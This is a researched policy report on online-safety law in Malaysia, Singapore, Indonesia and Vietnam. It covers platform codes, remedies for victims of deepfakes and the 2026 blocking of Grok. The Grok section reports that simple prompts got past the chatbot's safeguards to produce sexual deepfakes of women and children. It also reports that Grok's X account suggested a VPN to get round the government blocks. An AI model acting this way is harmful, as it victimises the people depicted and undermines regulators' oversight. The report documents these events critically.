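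### The codes of 2026

The Act leaves much of the detail to codes that MCMC writes. The law firm LHAG (2026) argued that the Grok controversy, soon after the Act took effect, showed that broad duties needed practical guidance. MCMC consulted on two draft codes from 12 February to 31 March, according to Digital Watch's *Malaysia expands online safety rules for platforms and digital services* (2026), and both took effect on 1 June.

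According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC issues Risk Mitigation Code and Child Protection Code* (2026), the Risk Mitigation Code requires each licensed company to assess at least once a year how its service could expose users to harmful content, keep written records, and act on what it finds. The assessment must cover high-risk periods such as national crises. The code also requires prominent labels on generated or manipulated media and strict identity checks on users and advertisers. The checks could hinder gangs that buy advertisements for deepfake investment schemes. Companies can use other measures if they convince MCMC that these work better.

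Each company must also publish an Online Safety Plan and send a copy to MCMC. According to Skrine's *Online Safety Act 2025*, the plan must show that the company has carried out the codes' measures. The regulations on these plans came into force on 1 July. The Act's risk assessments and advertiser checks are meant to work before unlawful content appears. Fulcrum's *Two Anwars on the Ballot?* (2026) describes the Act as a means of acting on such content afterwards, which fits the complaint rules but not the assessments and checks.

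The Child Protection Code has attracted more public attention because it bars children under 16 from holding accounts on social media platforms with at least eight million Malaysian users. Platforms must check ages against government records, such as the national identity card or a passport, though MCMC gave them a grace period. In August The Straits Times reported on a mother whose two pre-teen sons had joined TikTok by giving false ages. Companies had resisted checking official documents, apparently over privacy concerns, according to The Star's *Malaysia was confident in its social media ban* (2026).

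The government has responded mainly with warnings. In June Fahmi reminded Parliament of the RM10 million penalty. In July his deputy, Teo Nie Ching, said the ministry was still assessing how far platforms complied with the two codes (Astro Awani's *Kementerian Komunikasi nilai tahap pematuhan platform media sosial terhadap ONSA* (2026)). Two weeks later, Sutrisno's *Sekat akses, gantung lesen pengendali platform ingkar ONSA* (2026) reported that platforms defying the Act could face access blocks and suspended licences. A suspension would hurt a company that never applied for a licence only if MCMC then blocked its service.

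### The case against licensing

Most of the recent criticism concerns age checks. When the under-16 rule began, critics raised concerns about data protection and possible surveillance, according to *Malaysia bans social media accounts for children under 16 but questions remain* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. In *Malaysia Social Media Ban* (2026), SoyaCincau asked whether the checks could create new privacy and security risks for everyone. They could, because a platform cannot identify users under 16 without also checking adults. If the platform keeps the records, or they leak, they could link an anonymous account to a named person. This is a serious risk in Malaysia, where the regulator has asked platforms to remove criticism of the government.

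The breadth of the Act gives critics a second argument. Indecent content includes anything improper and "against generally accepted behavior or culture", and the minister can add categories by order, on MCMC's recommendation, without a vote in Parliament. Other critics doubt that the rules will achieve much. The day after the codes took effect, the Malaysian reform group Aliran published *Can Malaysia's new online safety rules change platform behaviour?*

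The government defends automatic registration mainly on grounds of jurisdiction. The legal affairs division of the Prime Minister's Department praised it for placing large foreign platforms under Malaysian law even if they have no presence in the country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC lauded for use of Deeming Provision for digital security* (2025). Most of the largest services did not obtain a licence in 2025, when they had to apply for one, which supports this argument. The government's answer on speech is weaker because the Act's ban on safety measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit a user's expression" applies to the measures platforms adopt to reduce risk, not to MCMC's removal orders.

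### Singapore's code and its undercover tests

Singapore imposes safety duties on platforms without using a licence or a user threshold. Under a 2022 amendment to the Broadcasting Act, IMDA names the services that must follow its Code of Practice for Online Safety, which took effect in July 2023. It chose Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and HardwareZone, a local forum. X has standing duties in Singapore but not in Malaysia because IMDA did not have to rely on X's user count.

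The Code covers sexual and violent content, suicide and self-harm, cyberbullying, threats to public health, and content that facilitates vice and organised crime. The six services must moderate such content, protect users under 18, handle complaints promptly and publish annual safety reports. They must also find and remove child sexual abuse material and terrorist content without waiting for complaints.

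IMDA checks the companies' accounts with "mystery shopper" tests. Its staff pose as ordinary users and report posts that break the platform's own rules, then record whether and how quickly the platform acts. They later alert the company to the posts it left up. In the first round, between August 2023 and July 2024, they reported more than 1,000 posts, according to Singapore Law Watch. This round produced the widely quoted finding that platforms did not act properly on more than half of legitimate complaints. The second edition of IMDA's report, published in 2026, gives these results:

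| Service | Valid reports acted on, 2024 | Valid reports acted on, 2025 | Average time to act, 2024 | Average time to act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 53% | 81% | 9 days | 4 days |
| HardwareZone | 89% | 93% | 3 days | 2 days |
| Instagram | 2% | 54% | 7 days | 4 days |
| TikTok | 39% | 25% | 5 days | 4 days |
| X | 54% | 74% | 10 days | 5 days |
| YouTube | 46% | 68% | 5 days | 4 days |

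The simple average across the six services rose from 47% to 66%, so the "more than half" finding is out of date as a summary. IMDA credits its own criticism for much of the improvement. That is plausible, especially for Instagram, whose jump from 2% suggests it had been neglecting reports it could handle. TikTok, however, got worse after the same criticism. Even a four-day wait is long for someone depicted in a sexual deepfake. Facebook acted on only 60% of the reported sexual content, well below its overall rate.

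The test is a limited measure of safety because it judges each platform by its own rules, so a service with lax rules could score well. It also uses only valid reports, while real users send many invalid ones. Facebook said that users in Singapore reported 3.2 million items in a year and that it acted on 130,100, about 4%. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the rest deserved action, because Facebook could not break its figures down by type of harm. The test results also do not separate AI-made content from other content.

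In its own searches, IMDA found 73 cases of Singapore-linked child sexual abuse material on X in 2025, up from 33 in 2024, even though it had shown X what to look for. It also found 17 cases of terrorist content from Singapore-based accounts on TikTok. It sent both companies letters of caution and placed them under "enhanced supervision", with regular meetings and further data due by 30 June 2026.

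Singapore has addressed fraud through the Online Criminal Harms Act rather than the Code, which has no separate category for it. Its directive to Meta on impersonation scams imposes a standing duty on that company alone. In September 2025 the Ministry of Home Affairs warned Meta of a fine of up to S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day, unless it introduced stronger measures, including facial recognition, by the end of the month (Connected to India's *Singapore moves to tighten online safety laws*).

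The Code for social media does not cover stand-alone AI apps, but a separate code requires the largest app stores to stop children downloading apps unsuitable for their age. This gives IMDA some influence over AI image apps from foreign developers, but only over children's downloads from app stores.

### Indonesia's child-protection regulation

Indonesia's standing duties come from Government Regulation 17 of 2025 on protecting children online. Ministerial Regulation 9 of 2026, issued under it, introduced restrictions on under-16s in March 2026 for platforms that the government classes as high-risk. Mayer Brown lists YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram among them. Companies must also assess their own risks, set the strictest privacy settings by default on products aimed at children, and assess how products that children use affect children's personal data.

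The age limit applies to the whole platform, so a child who cannot hold an Instagram account also cannot use the AI tools that require one. For older teenagers, Meta would presumably have to include those tools in its risk assessment. The rules may also cover stand-alone chatbots that children use, since the data-protection duty applies to products and not only to social media. But the four platforms Mayer Brown names are all social media or video services, and the under-16 limit would apply to a chatbot only if the government also classed it as high-risk.

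## Offences and remedies for people shown in deepfakes

Removal orders and platform duties operate mainly between a regulator and a company. A woman shown in a sexual deepfake will want it removed within hours, and she may also want to find out who made it, claim compensation and see that person prosecuted. Singapore has passed a law that covers removal, identification and compensation. In Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam, she depends more on the police and on offences mostly written before deepfakes existed.

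### Which deepfakes Singapore's new law covers

Singapore's Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025. Some MPs had worried that the agency the Act created, the Online Safety Commission, would intrude on privacy or have too much power, according to Asia News Network's *Singapore Parliament passes online harms Bill* (2025). The commission opened on 29 June 2026 with about 40 staff. Francis Ng, a former deputy chief prosecutor, heads it as Commissioner of Online Safety.

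The Act lists 13 harms, and the Commission handles five of them so far:

- online harassment
- online stalking
- doxxing, which means publishing someone's identifying details in order to harass them
- intimate image abuse
- image-based child abuse

The other eight are to follow in stages. They are online impersonation, "inauthentic material abuse", disclosure of private information, false material, statements that harm a reputation, instigation of disproportionate harm, incitement of enmity, and incitement of violence. The government says it began with the most prevalent and severe harms.

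Leaving inauthentic material abuse, the category written for deepfakes, until later creates only a small gap for sexual deepfakes, because they can also count as intimate images. The Government Gazette's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025), the text that went to Parliament, defines an intimate image to include one "altered or generated by any means", and its examples include a realistic AI-made video of a person in a sexual act. The image must show a person's genital or anal region or a woman's breasts, whether bare or covered by underwear, or a private act such as showering or sex. In *Second Reading Opening Speech By MOS Rahayu Mahzam*, Mahzam confirmed to MPs that AI-generated images count.

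The gap is larger for other deepfakes. A fake recording of a teacher confessing to theft is not covered until the later category takes effect, unless it is abusive enough to count as harassment. The teacher can still sue for defamation under the common law (Koh 2026, *OSRA, OCHA, POHA*).

Some sexual deepfakes may not meet the definition of an intimate image. AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) describes a content creator who spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos of a stranger kissing and groping her. The man who made them lives abroad and also sent rape and death threats. A fake kiss shows no private parts and is not something people normally do only in private, so these videos may not qualify. They would probably count as harassment, which includes sexual material likely to cause distress, but harassment complaints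 go through a slower process.

A label could cause a similar problem. Under the Bill, a video with a prominent notice that it is AI-made does not count as inauthentic material abuse, because viewers would not believe it. The Bill gives no example of a labelled sexual deepfake, but it says that a face pasted onto a cartoon is not an intimate image, because nobody would believe the person was performing the act. By that reasoning, a man could post a realistic sexual deepfake of a colleague, label it "AI", and argue that it is only harassment. Courts and the Commissioner may well reject the argument, since the humiliation depends little on whether viewers think the deepfake is real.

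### Getting the video taken down

Victims of intimate image abuse, child abuse imagery and doxxing can go straight to the Online Safety Commission. Victims of harassment or stalking must first report the material to the platform and can go to the Commission if the platform does not respond adequately within 24 hours, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026). Reporting is free, and parents can report for a child under 18.

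The Commissioner needs only "reason to suspect" that the harm occurred, and under the Bill he can rely on the report alone, without hearing from the person who posted the video. But he cannot act without a report, so a woman who does not know that a deepfake of her is circulating gets no help until someone tells her. Squire Patton Boggs' *Singapore's Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* contrasts this requirement with Australia, whose eSafety Commissioner can open investigations unprompted.

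The Commissioner can issue directions to the poster, the administrator of a group or page, or the platform. These can require the poster to remove the video and anything similar, and never to post such material again. They can require a platform to hide the video from users in Singapore and restrict the poster's account. Facebook, HardwareZone, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube can also be ordered to hide identical copies, and to restrict new accounts that they know or ought to know the same person has opened, for up to two years.

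A cropped or re-edited copy is not identical, as with Singapore's directions against scams. The Bill lets the Commissioner get around this by ordering the six services to hide all material that shares an identifier, such as a username or a particular term, including later posts. Such an order is valid even if it also covers harmless posts. If the identifier were the victim's name, the order could hide news reports about her case.

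Ignoring a direction is a crime, and the Commissioner can then have internet providers block the site or app stores withdraw the app. According to *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims* (Lee and Koh, 2026), each direction carries a deadline, but the Commission has none of its own.

Either side has 14 days to ask the Commissioner to reconsider a decision, and can then pay S$200 to take the case to an appeal panel. The direction normally stays in force during this process. The minister appoints the Commissioner and the panel, and can direct the Commissioner. Public agencies cannot receive orders under the Act. These arrangements matter little for sexual deepfakes, but they will matter more once the Commission handles false material and statements that harm a reputation. For those categories, the Bill mostly limits the Commissioner to ordering platforms or posters to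 carry the victim's reply. He can have false material taken down only if it links the victim to a business, an investment or a request for money, as a deepfake endorsement does.

### Suing the poster, the group administrator or the platform

The Act also lets the victim sue. Anyone who shares an intimate image of her without consent is liable, whether or not they made it. Singapore Statutes Online (2025) lists three defences: that the conduct was reasonable, that the sharer had reasonable grounds to believe she consented, or that the sharer did not know and had no reason to suspect what the material was. Believing the image was fake is not a defence in itself. But the Act covers sharing, so it does not apply to someone who makes a sexual deepfake and never shows it to anyone.

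Sending the video to one other person is enough, and a chat group counts as an online location whose administrator can be liable. Malaysia's Online Safety Act, by contrast, exempts private messaging.

Platforms are liable only if they fail to respond reasonably after the victim sends them a formal Online Harm Notice, and the same applies to administrators who did not set up their group for abuse. Eleven large services, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Reddit, have six hours to act on intimate images that show exposed private parts, 24 hours on other intimate images and 48 hours on the remaining harms. A platform that misses a limit can still argue in court that the limit was unreasonable in the circumstances. These limits are much shorter than the several-day waits IMDA found in its complaint tests, but victims have to go to court to enforce them.

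A court must award at least S$5,000 for each intimate image, so victims do not have to quantify their distress. Lee and Koh report that a platform's liability is capped at S$500,000 per case, which is still enough to pay for a lawyer.

A victim cannot sue a poster she cannot identify, so the Commissioner can require the six services to collect information that identifies the user, if necessary by making the user supply it before using the service again. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to S$500,000, plus S$50,000 a day if it continues to refuse after conviction. *Singapore's online harms agency to start on June 29* (Lee, 2026) lists names, verified phone numbers and credit card details among the data that platforms may have to hand over.

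The victim can then apply for the information in order to sue, normally within 12 months. She may use it only for that purpose, and breaking the conditions is an offence punishable by up to a year in prison. This restriction protects people whom the Commissioner has wrongly suspected, because he needs only reasonable suspicion to disclose a name. It could also stop a victim from warning others about the man named, even if she knows him.

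Separately, under Singapore's Penal Code, a person who distributes an intimate image without consent, or threatens to, faces up to five years in prison. The offence covers altered images. Someone who uses a fake to demand money also commits extortion.

### The Commission's first months

The Commission received around 200 reports in its first month. One pornographic website complied with an order to remove a video that someone had uploaded without the victim's consent (Koh, 2026, *Young victims of doxing among 200 cases*). This is encouraging because the site is not one of the six services with extra duties. By the end of the second month, the total had passed 500, and the Commission had resolved more than 90% of the reports it referred to platforms (Sardar, 2026, *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*).

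Most of the reports concerned doxxing and harassment. The published totals do not show how many reports involved synthetic images, though Ng spoke of an AI sextortion case in an interview for *500+ reports in 2 months* (Zachariah, 2026).

SG Her Empowerment, a non-profit organisation that runs a support centre for victims, surveyed 1,048 people aged 15 and over in April 2026. Among those under 35, men were more likely than women to report sexual deepfakes of themselves, Koh writes. This is surprising, since the cases that reach the press mostly involve women and girls. Sextortion gangs often target men, which may explain part of the difference, but the result comes from a small subgroup and needs confirmation.

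### Malaysia's Cybercrime Bill

A Malaysian victim can complain to the platform and then to MCMC, which can have the video removed. Nearly all removals still come through MCMC's older, informal requests. In January and February 2026 the authorities made 115,161 removal requests under the Communications and Multimedia Act, and platforms carried out about 90% of them, according to The Vibes' *Strong early compliance seen with online content removal under new laws* (2026). The new Online Safety Act accounted for 32 cases, 31 of which ended in removal.

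Criminal law is weaker. The Computer Crimes Act 1997 covers breaking into computers and tampering with data. A boy who copies a classmate's public photograph and puts her face on a naked body therefore commits no offence under it. Prosecutors have to use section 233, which carries a maximum of two years in prison, or Penal Code offences on obscene material and insulting a person's modesty.

On 1 July 2026 Malaysia's lower house passed the Cybercrime Bill 2026, which would repeal the 1997 Act. Deputy Prime Minister Ahmad Zahid Hamidi said existing law was inadequate against digitally manipulated content and the sharing of intimate images without consent (The Star, *New cybercrime law to tackle deepfakes, intimate images, says Zahid*, 2026). Much of the debate was about police powers, and he assured MPs that investigators could get only the specific data named in a written notice (Sallehuddin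 and Rahim, *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better*, 2026).

The Bill is meant to bring Malaysia into line with the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention and the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Neither treaty fully fits sexual deepfakes. The Budapest Convention's forgery offence covers creating false data so that others will treat it as authentic for legal purposes, which suits a fake identity document better than a video made to humiliate a classmate. The UN treaty covers sharing intimate images, but defines them as recordings of something that was private when it was recorded, and a deepfake does not record a real private moment.

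States can go further than the treaties, so protection in Malaysia depends on how its law defines an image and what intent prosecutors must prove. The UN treaty lets states require an intent to cause harm. Under that requirement, a boy who sells fakes of his classmates could argue that he wanted money and hoped they would never find out. Singapore's Act avoids this problem because its test is only whether a reasonable person would expect the image to cause distress.

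After the July vote, the Bill still needed the Senate's approval, royal assent and a commencement date before it could come into force. Malaysia's constitution bars retrospective criminal offences, so the new law will not apply to deepfakes shared before it starts.

### Indonesia

Indonesian prosecutors have several laws to choose from. The Sexual Violence Crimes Law of 2022 most directly serves victims' interests, giving them a right to compensation from the offender and to the removal of sexual content. But its offence of electronic sexual violence concerns sexual recordings or screenshots taken without consent, and sexual material sent to an unwilling recipient. A deepfake made from an ordinary photograph and sent to willing recipients fits neither description well.

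Pornography offences are easier to prove because the prosecutor does not have to show lack of consent. Indonesia's new Criminal Code, in force since January 2026, punishes making or distributing pornography with up to ten years in prison. But these rules protect public decency rather than the person shown. The Pornography Law of 2008 also prohibits willingly appearing in pornography, so a woman who reports a convincing deepfake may first have to persuade the police that it is fake.

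The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 makes it a crime to falsify personal data for gain in a way that could harm someone, with up to six years in prison. Because the offence requires gain, it applies more readily to someone who uses a deepfake for blackmail or sells it than to a student who wants to humiliate a classmate.

The Electronic Information and Transactions Law has the heaviest penalty, up to 12 years in prison for manipulating electronic information so that it appears authentic. Police used this offence in January 2025 to arrest a man in Lampung over the deepfakes of President Prabowo. The offence does not mention sex or consent, and could also apply to a sexual deepfake. In late 2025 police in Central Java named a law student as a suspect over sexual videos that used the faces of pupils from his former school in Semarang. As in the university case, the suspect came from the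 same community as the people shown.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's Civil Code gives everyone a right to their own image. Victims can ask a court to make the offender withdraw and destroy the material, stop using their likeness and pay damages, but they have to know who the offender is. The cybersecurity law bans using AI to fake another person's image or voice, which gives the police a clear ground to intervene.

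Prosecutors seeking prison sentences use the Criminal Code's offences of humiliating another person, distributing obscene material and extortion. Humiliation over a computer network normally carries up to two years in prison. The obscenity offence depends partly on the number of files or recipients, so one fake sent to one person may not qualify. The ring that INTERPOL described used AI-generated identities to get past bank checks. Police were pursuing it for money laundering, which does not require them to prove anything about a victim's likeness.

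### Speed, cost and offenders abroad

| State | Fastest official route to removal | Cost to the victim | Finding an anonymous maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Online Safety Commission, with a deadline in each direction | Free to report; legal costs if she sues | Commissioner can obtain the identity and disclose it for a lawsuit |
| Malaysia | Complaint to the platform, then MCMC | Free to complain | Police investigation |
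| Indonesia | Komdigi order, 24 hours or 4 if urgent | Free to report; compensation usually depends on a conviction | Police investigation |
| Vietnam | Ministry request, 24 hours | Free to report; legal costs if she sues | Police investigation |

Indonesia and Vietnam set fixed deadlines for platforms, but these start only when a ministry sends its request, and the victim cannot make the ministry send one. Singapore's Commission sets no fixed deadlines, but if the Commissioner declines to act, the victim can ask for reconsideration and then appeal.

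Only Singapore gives a person shown in a deepfake video a way to learn who posted it without waiting for a criminal investigation. This process works best when the poster registered with a real phone number, because the platform may have nothing useful to hand over about someone who used a disposable number and hid their internet connection.

None of the four countries can easily punish an offender in another country. Singapore can legally issue directions to anyone in the world, but a man abroad has little reason to obey them. For the content creator whose harasser lives overseas, the practical remedy is an order to TikTok to hide the videos and block his accounts for users in Singapore. Her relatives in Malaysia might still see the videos, because the Commissioner's orders to platforms cover only access from Singapore. Even if she learned his name and won damages, she would probably need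 a court in his country to make him pay.

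## The blocking of Grok in 2026

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok because it was generating sexual deepfakes of women and children on request. All three had restored access by early February, after promises from its developer, xAI, and from X, the platform xAI owns. This is the region's clearest example of what happens when governments press a frontier developer, although authorities in Europe, India and the United States were pressing the same company at the same time.

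### What Grok did on X

Grok has its own website and app, and an account on X that replies to users who mention it. A plain request such as "put her in a bikini", made in reply to a stranger's photograph, was enough to get past the safeguards, and the account would post the altered picture publicly, where the woman and her followers could see it. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, found in a sample of 50,000 requests that 95% of mentions of the account were replies to other people's posts and that 83% of those asking appeared to be men.

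The habit spread during December 2025 and accelerated on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Removal orders could not keep up with the images Grok was generating, and only xAI could stop them at the source. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January.

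### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One AI model picked out the images of women, a second judged whether they were sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. It classified them with an OpenAI model, according to Red Hot Cyber, and found that 65% were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives a total of 4.6 million images for the period, which would mean about three million were sexualised. This estimate is higher than the newspaper's partly because it includes men and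 children and covers two more days. CCDH also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample, which its staff checked by hand. With so few images, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH is also not a neutral party, because Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech and lost, and his appeal was still pending in January. However, the newspaper reached a total of the same order of magnitude from a separate sample.

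Neither study could establish whether the people shown had consented, so their figures are not counts of non-consensual intimate imagery. The share of requests that were replies to other people's posts suggests that consent was uncommon. Neither study gives a figure for Southeast Asia, and local complaints were few. MCMC had recorded 17 in Malaysia by 22 January, including police reports and social media tags.

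### From the first notice to the last restoration

MCMC was the first regulator in the region to make demands of X and xAI. It sent them notices on 3 and 8 January to request technical safeguards and effective moderation. According to Bernama, X's replies on 7 and 9 January dealt mainly with how users could report images. MCMC found the replies inadequate because they did not address the risks in the tool's design.

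Meanwhile X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers, on 8 January in the United States and 9 January in Asia. This reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images. AI Forensics found that verified users' share of generations rose from 22% to virtually all, and concluded that X had monetised the restriction.

On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day. On 13 January MCMC announced that it had appointed lawyers to take X and xAI to court. MCMC argued that X and xAI could be liable for images that users had requested because the companies controlled Grok's design, deployment and moderation (The Star, *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos*, 2026).

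X announced its main changes on 14 January, US time. The Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X would also "geoblock" the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear, refusing such requests from users in places where the images are illegal. xAI was doing something similar for the Grok app. The Philippines went ahead with its block on 16 January anyway.

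| Date, 2026 | X and xAI | Southeast Asia | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 January | Musk warns users against making illegal content | MCMC sends first notice | France opens an investigation |
| 8–9 January | X limits the account's image tools to paying users | MCMC sends second notice | European Commission orders X to keep its Grok records |
| 10–11 January | – | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | India says X has removed thousands of posts |
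| 12–13 January | – | MCMC appoints lawyers | Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation |
| 14–16 January | X announces editing limits and geoblocks | Philippines blocks Grok | California opens an investigation |
| 21–23 January | X and xAI give assurances | Philippines, then Malaysia, restore access | – |
| Late January | – | – | EU opens an investigation into Grok |
| 1 February | X has given Indonesia a written commitment | Indonesia restores access conditionally | – |

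### The legal grounds

None of the three governments used a law on AI. In Indonesia, Komdigi relied on Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which it also uses for removal orders. A press digest from the library of Indonesia's parliament, Perpustakaan DPR, cites Article 9, which obliges private operators to keep prohibited content off their systems. Alexander Sabar, the Komdigi official in charge of digital supervision, said initial findings showed that Grok had no effective safeguard against pornography based on real photographs of Indonesian residents. The ministry also summoned X to explain itself and present concrete technical measures, according to Antara.

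Indonesia's Constitutional Court has explained that the law on electronic information leaves the details of the blocking power to a 2019 government regulation, which in turn leaves the technical procedure for restoring access to the ministry's Regulation 5. The ministry therefore wrote the procedure that it applied to Grok.

MCMC's notices cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act. The section penalises whoever sends an unlawful message, and a court would have to decide whether that includes a company whose software generates and posts an image. Section 233 does not itself provide for access blocks. The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026) reports that the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told Parliament that MCMC had directed internet providers to restrict Grok after the notices failed, and that the government's actions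 were in line with both the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Online Safety Act.

The Philippine cybercrime agency, the CICC, cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, and the telecoms regulator then ordered every internet provider to block Grok (GMA News, *DICT*). Henry Aguda, the minister for information and communications technology, also relied on a 2009 law against child pornography (Delumen, 2026, *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*).

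Trajano (2026) argues in *Grok*, a commentary from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, that the three governments acted because they already had the legal and practical means, having blocked pornography and gambling sites for years. She rejects religious conservatism as the explanation because other religious societies saw similar harms and did not act as aggressively. The existing means convincingly explain how quickly the governments acted, but conservative pornography laws probably still mattered in Indonesia and Malaysia, since they made it easy to call the images illegal without first deciding whether anyone had consented.

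### What an access block reaches

Each internet provider had to carry out the block itself, Aguda told reporters, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH gov't moves to block Grok as officials flag deepfake risks*. One common method is to alter the directory that turns a site's name into a numerical address, so that it sends customers' browsers to the provider's own server. When customers of the Philippine provider Globe tried to open Grok's website, their browsers warned that the connection was not private because the security certificate belonged to a Globe "forbidden access" page, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026). That warning fits this method.

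The blocks covered Grok's website and app but left X open. Internet providers generally cannot filter out one account's posts, and the governments were unwilling to block X. *Deepfake nudes inflict real harm despite being fake* (Lee, 2026) reported that people in Malaysia and Indonesia could still use Grok within X. BitPinas found the same in the Philippines, though some users of X's mobile app got a connection error when they tried the chatbot features, perhaps because those features contact Grok's own servers.

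The blocks therefore missed the public X account that had caused the scandal, but they did cover Grok's app and website. AI Forensics reported that Grok Imagine, the image and video generator available there, produced full nudity and sexual acts, which were far more explicit than anything the account posted on X.

People could also get round the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok's account on X apologised for the inconvenience and suggested that a VPN "might help bypass the restriction". A VPN may also get round X's geoblocks if they depend on where a user appears to be.

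### The terms of return

The Philippine block lasted five days. xAI promised to disable the features that could make deepfakes and to exclude pornography entirely, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI after xAI issues safety pledge* (2026). Aguda's department had asked for "concrete, enforceable actions, not just assurances". Several agencies carried out a technical assessment before access returned on 21 January, but the department relied on information from xAI to conclude that the company had dealt with the immediate misuse, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026).

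Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after Fahmi and MCMC met X's representatives. X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place, and MCMC said it would keep monitoring and deal firmly with violations, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). That report does not mention the planned lawsuit. Fahmi had already told Parliament that people could no longer use Grok to generate sexually explicit images, but this claim went further than the evidence supported.

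Indonesia kept Grok blocked for 22 days and got a written commitment from X with what Sabar called concrete steps. AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reported that the restoration was conditional and that the ministry could suspend Grok again if it found violations.

None of these accounts mentions a target that Grok had to meet, such as a maximum failure rate on a set of test requests, or a fine for breaking the promises. The main sanction was another block. To impose one, a government would first have to show that Grok was still failing, and a public test would have made that much easier.

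### Singapore and Vietnam

Singapore did not block Grok. On 20 January, IMDA said it was "engaging" X, which already had to follow its online safety code (Koh, 2026). MP He Ting Ru asked in Parliament whether the government would consider an outright ban. In its written reply, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information did not answer the question, but said that the police had received no reports about such images by January and noted that X had taken measures "globally" (MDDI, 2026). In a second answer the same day, the ministry pointed to the safety codes for social media services and app stores and to the forthcoming Online Safety Commission (MDDI, 2026).

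Grok became more popular in Singapore during the scandal. It was among the top ten free apps on Google's store for most of January, and on Apple's store it rose from roughly between 100th and 130th place in October to the top 25, according to The Star's *Singapore users flocking to Elon Musk's Grok despite deepfake controversy* (2026). The publicity may have attracted users, though the rankings don't show what they wanted it for.

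Vietnam did not block Grok, and regional coverage reports no public action by its regulators. Its ban on using AI to fake another person's image was not yet in force in January, but officials could already put pressure on X under the older decree on online content.

### Did the blocks change Grok?

The limit to paying users came before any country had blocked Grok, so the blocks did not cause it. X made its main announcement four days after the first block and before the Philippine one, so only the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks could have influenced it.

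X's move from user reporting to technical measures closely matched the demands of MCMC, which had rejected user reporting and asked for technical measures. The promise to geoblock images where they are illegal suited countries with strict pornography laws. The companies also took the governments seriously enough to negotiate. xAI contacted Aguda itself, and X sent representatives to meet a Malaysian minister and gave Indonesia a written commitment.

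But larger markets were threatening stronger action. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, and the British government warned that X could be fined up to 10% of its qualifying global revenue and blocked by court order, according to Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. India had given xAI 72 hours to report on changes, and the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its records. California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day of X's announcement. LexisNexis' *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that 28 civil society groups urged Apple and Google that same day to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Losing those stores would have cost xAI far more than losing Malaysia, where X says it has fewer than eight million users.

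AI Forensics found that about half the images the Grok account generated in late December showed people in minimal attire, and that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. X had therefore probably begun to tighten the tool before it announced any changes, so California's investigation and the app store campaign probably did not cause the first improvement. The blocks may have caused it, but so may the British, Indian and EU measures.

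X has not said which government most influenced its decision to restrict the account. The blocks probably added to the pressure, partly because they showed that governments would do more than issue statements, but X would quite likely have restricted the account without them. The blocks most clearly affected the separate assurances that X and xAI gave the three governments.

The ban on editing real people into revealing clothing applied to the Grok account in every country, so Singapore got it without blocking Grok. The limits on generating such images, on X and in the app, applied only where the images were illegal. xAI made a broader promise to the Philippines, where the CICC said Grok would no longer allow any content manipulation. If xAI kept that promise, Filipino users had a more restricted product than people in most other countries.

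### Later tests

The account on X did improve. Conger and colleagues found that in the week after the announcement it largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Users can easily get around a rule that lists forbidden garments by asking for ones that aren't listed.

The app and website, however, still let users generate sexual content in private, Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January, the day before Malaysia restored access. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images and videos made with Grok Imagine that showed people who appeared to be minors, according to its summary, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), and it passed them to French regulators.

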